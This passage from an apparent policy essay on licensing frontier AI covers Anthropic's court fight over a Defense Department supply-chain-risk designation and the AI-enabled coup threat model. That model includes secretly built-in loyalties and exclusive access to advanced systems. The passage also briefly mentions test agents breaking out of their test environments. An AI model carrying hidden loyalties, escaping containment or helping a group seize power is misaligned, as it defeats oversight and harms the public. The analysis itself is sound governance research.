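Motive is also at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models.

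Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
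|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether they could act without warning | No, they had shown no urgency | Yes, given the need for urgency |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum's main claim was that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model during a military operation. Anthropic could not, and the government stopped defending the claim. The court thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone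 had asked.

Officials had also behaved as if they did not believe in the danger. They had considered forcing Anthropic to supply its models, and they kept negotiating with the company after the designation.

The appeals court gave the government much more discretion. It accepted that Anthropic had no control over a model after deployment, but thought the company's training could still limit military operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at another agency. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during active operations, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the other one, required malicious intent.

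Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling, noting that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The firm fears that merely criticising the government might now make a company a supply chain risk. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) puts the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California court gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. He has a point about contracts, since even the California court agreed that the department could buy its AI from someone else. But Hegseth also tried to stop Anthropic trading with other companies, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

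On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed this on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under one law, while a permanent injunction blocks the broader designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

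Losing military contracts is less serious than losing permission to train, because Anthropic could still sell to everyone else, whereas a developer without a training licence might have no future product. If courts defer this much to officials over a contract, they would probably defer as much to a licensing body that cited national security.

Favouritism would be harder to detect than punishment, because the person who benefits has no reason to complain. Conner, for the Center for American Progress, imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and secretly refusing the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both hypothetical cases are possible because the government has not published its framework for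 reviewing models, so nobody outside government could check who was on the list of trusted partners or why.

A bipartisan commission whose members served fixed terms would make such favours harder to arrange, provided the courts let Congress protect those members from dismissal. Published criteria would also help. If they required the same access for any national party committee that met the same security conditions, the Democrats in Conner's example could cite that rule.

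### What can stay secret

The Atomic Energy Commission also kept safety research secret. In 1964 and 1965, its scientists updated an estimate of the worst accident that a large reactor could have, and concluded that it might kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The Commission didn't publish the work until 1973. Publishing it would not have helped anyone to attack a reactor, but would have embarrassed an agency that was promoting reactors. Officials could say that readers might mistake these extreme cases, which had no probabilities attached, for predictions.

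AI has real secrets, such as unrepaired software flaws, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test questions. A licensing body should withhold these, but most of what outsiders need in order to judge its fairness is less sensitive:

| Subject | What the body can publish | What only vetted outsiders should see |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | The criteria, the organisations approved and the number refused | Names and accounts of individual users |
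| Tests | Which dangers they cover, who ran them and the result | The questions and any working attacks |
| Decisions | The rule applied, the main reasons and how members voted | Details that would help someone repeat the danger |
| Incidents | What happened, who noticed it and when | Flaws that nobody has yet repaired |
| Security | The level required and whether the developer reached it | Network plans and the location of the weights |

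Some entries need to be published later than others, because thieves could use a list of organisations with a powerful hacking model to find targets. A licensing body might withhold a small company's name until its security had passed inspection. Anthropic named large Glasswing partners on the first day, which suggests that the risk is often acceptable.

Officials are sometimes right that only they can judge what is sensitive, because a harmless detail can become dangerous in combination with others. But they also tend to claim more secrecy than they need. In the California case, the government argued that the law let it limit disclosure about supply chain risks, yet it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket. A judge or an inspector with a security clearance should therefore be able to read the full file and order the licensing body to release more of it. The body could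 also set an expiry date for each secret. Details of a flaw, for example, no longer need protection once users have installed the repair.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Licensing deliberately gives a few people access to AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that such exclusive access to sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take control of a country.

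They argue that coups are difficult because a leader who wants to seize power needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers were slow to follow orders, 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to reject the decree, and he lifted it about six hours after announcing it. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, human reluctance would no longer protect against a coup.

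Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this possible. Leaders could deploy systems openly loyal to them, for example in the armed forces. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might carry over to later models that the first one helped to train. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The third way applies most directly to licensing. If AI could do most AI research, a developer might turn a small lead into a very large one within months, and its leaders could use millions of copies of the model before outsiders understood what it could do.

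The argument holds only if several conditions are all met. AI must be able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, including those who do physical work, and it must reliably obey the plotters. The plotters must also have a long enough lead, and everyone else must fail to notice or to stop them.

The first of these seems furthest from true, since armies still depend on people to hold streets and buildings. The break-ins of 2026 give some reason to doubt the second, because AI companies could not keep their own test agents inside their test environments. A plotter would take a considerable risk by using such systems. But a model that usually obeys could still help with propaganda or surveillance, and companies are working hard to make their models more obedient.

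American companies now have only short leads over one another, so competitors have a good chance of noticing what a rival's model can do. A pause that exempted a single developer would remove that protection. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met. The chance of all four being met would be about 6%. If a licensing scheme kept several developers close together, and this cut the chance of a decisive lead to 10%, the chance of all four would fall to 1.25%. The conditions are in fact linked, because a developer with a very long lead would also find it easier to replace people and hide its plans, so cutting the lead might help more than it does in this example.

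This conflicts with the unilateralist's curse, which is a reason to have as few licensees as possible. One way to reduce the conflict is to let few organisations train the most advanced models but let many see what those models can do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about capabilities, give several independent groups access, and audit models for hidden loyalties. Congress, the courts and an opposition party could each have a security-cleared technical team with access to the same model as the president's staff, without needing a copy of the weights.

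They also want models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. The Anthropic dispute shows how hard it may be to keep such a rule. The company's limits on military use were contractual, and it could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Only the model's training could therefore make it refuse within the government's own systems. The appeals court has now allowed the government to exclude a supplier partly because its model might refuse.

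An official could fairly reply that letting a company decide what an elected government may do with a vital technology concentrates power in the company instead. A law that listed the forbidden uses and applied to every supplier would be better than a contract, because neither the company nor the defense secretary could change it alone.

### Who answers for an approved harm

Suppose a licensing body approves Tarn's model, Tarn keeps to every condition, and the model then helps someone shut down a hospital network. Tarn can say it did what the experts required, and the licensing body can say it relied on Tarn's evidence. If private verifiers checked the safety case, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, there is a third party to blame.

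A licence doesn't normally protect its holder from a lawsuit. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company was careful, but not as proof. Congress can change this, and two medical cases show how much depends on a statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient during surgery. The Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and the law on devices overrides conflicting state requirements. The law on prescription drugs contained no similar clause. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep millions of dollars in damages from a drug company, although the same agency had approved the drug's label.

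Some proposals would give AI developers part of this protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would have government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and would shield those developers from claims over what customers did with their models. The shield would give companies a strong reason to join and spare them liability for their customers' crimes. A compulsory licence would not need this incentive, because companies would have to apply anyway. The shield would also be most valuable to a company that knew of a danger the certifier had missed, unless the law withdrew protection from anyone who had concealed evidence.

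Suing the licensing body is harder. The US government has kept its immunity for decisions that involve judgement, such as whether a model is safe enough. It loses that immunity when officials ignore a definite duty. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine. The Supreme Court allowed the family to sue over the claim that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. Precise rules make a licensing body easier to hold responsible. If the law said that Tarn could not train without a security inspection, officials who skipped the inspection could face a lawsuit, but if it required only "adequate" security, they probably couldn't.

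Neither kind of lawsuit would work well after a catastrophe. With revenue of $20 billion a year, Tarn could not pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of having to pay that much would deter it little more than the threat of having to pay $50 billion. The Price-Anderson Act partly solves this problem for nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required reactor owners to carry insurance and has capped what they owe. All the owners now contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion after a serious accident, which gives them a reason to watch each other. Victims of such an accident don't have to prove that the operator was careless. The cap also works as a subsidy, because Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage above it.

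A similar fund for frontier AI would be easy to set up among five or ten developers. It would compensate victims without a long argument about fault, but developers at fault should still be liable. The licence could state that approval is no defence for a developer that withheld evidence or ignored a warning. It could also name the official who signed the approval and require an independent investigation of any serious harm, covering the licensing body's decisions as well as Tarn's.

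### Where the safeguards conflict

Each of the usual safeguards protects against one or two of these dangers and can make another worse.

| Safeguard | Mainly protects against | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouritism | Developers train models to meet the letter of the test |
| Written reasons | Arbitrary decisions | Details may help attackers |
| Appeal | Mistakes and political punishment | A dangerous model may keep running |
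| Separating promotion from regulation | Capture | The regulator has little reason to approve anything |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Capture | Fewer experts can serve |
| Expiry dates | Outdated approvals | Officials get regular chances to punish a critic |
| Outside inspectors | Concealment | More people know the secrets |
| Legislative override | Abuse by the executive | Companies lobby legislators instead |

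The most serious conflict is between allowing appeals and acting quickly. If Tarn can keep training until a court has heard its appeal, a real danger continues for months, but if the licensing body can suspend Tarn before hearing its side, a mistaken or malicious suspension may last just as long.

The choice should depend partly on how likely the danger is. Suppose officials think a warning about Tarn's model has a 10% chance of being right. A suspension would then be nine times as likely to be mistaken as justified, so suspending the model at once makes sense if a day of real danger would do more than nine times as much harm as a day of mistaken suspension. If a suspension cost Tarn all its revenue, about $55 million a day, the danger would have to do at least $490 million of harm a day. The possibility that a model is attacking hospitals could easily justify immediate suspension on this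 basis, but a late report could not.

Officials may exaggerate the danger, so the length of the suspension matters as much as its start. Anthropic filed its challenge in Washington on 9 March. In April the court refused to put the designation on hold while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court agreed to move quickly, but its ruling came 200 days after the filing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that waited that long could lose its place at the frontier even if it won its appeal.

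An emergency suspension should therefore take effect immediately but end quickly unless officials can justify it. The rules could require them to give reasons within a day and defend the order before a judge with a security clearance within a week. The order could lapse automatically if the judge had not confirmed it by then. Even in an emergency, officials could usually call the company first. The Defense Department would have learned in one conversation with Anthropic that the company could not switch off a deployed model.

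A short licence lets the licensing body update its conditions as models improve. But a developer that must reapply every six months may avoid criticising the government that decides whether to renew its licence, particularly if the law gives it no right to a hearing when the licence expires. Renewal should be automatic for a developer that meets the published conditions, and officials should have to give a reason for refusing.

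A legislative override would be a weak check on a president's own favouritism. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so overturning that favouritism would normally take two-thirds of both houses. Congress would have more control if emergency powers lapsed after a fixed period unless it voted to renew them, because a president who wanted to keep a restriction would then need a majority.

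Most of these safeguards also protect only applicants and licence holders, as the appeals in British embryo licensing do. The unions in the Fermi case did get a hearing, although they lost. A licensing body could let outsiders challenge an approval before training began, or pay an independent advocate, who could see the secret evidence, to argue against each application. The advocate would need a strict deadline, because a competitor could otherwise use the challenge to delay a safe model.
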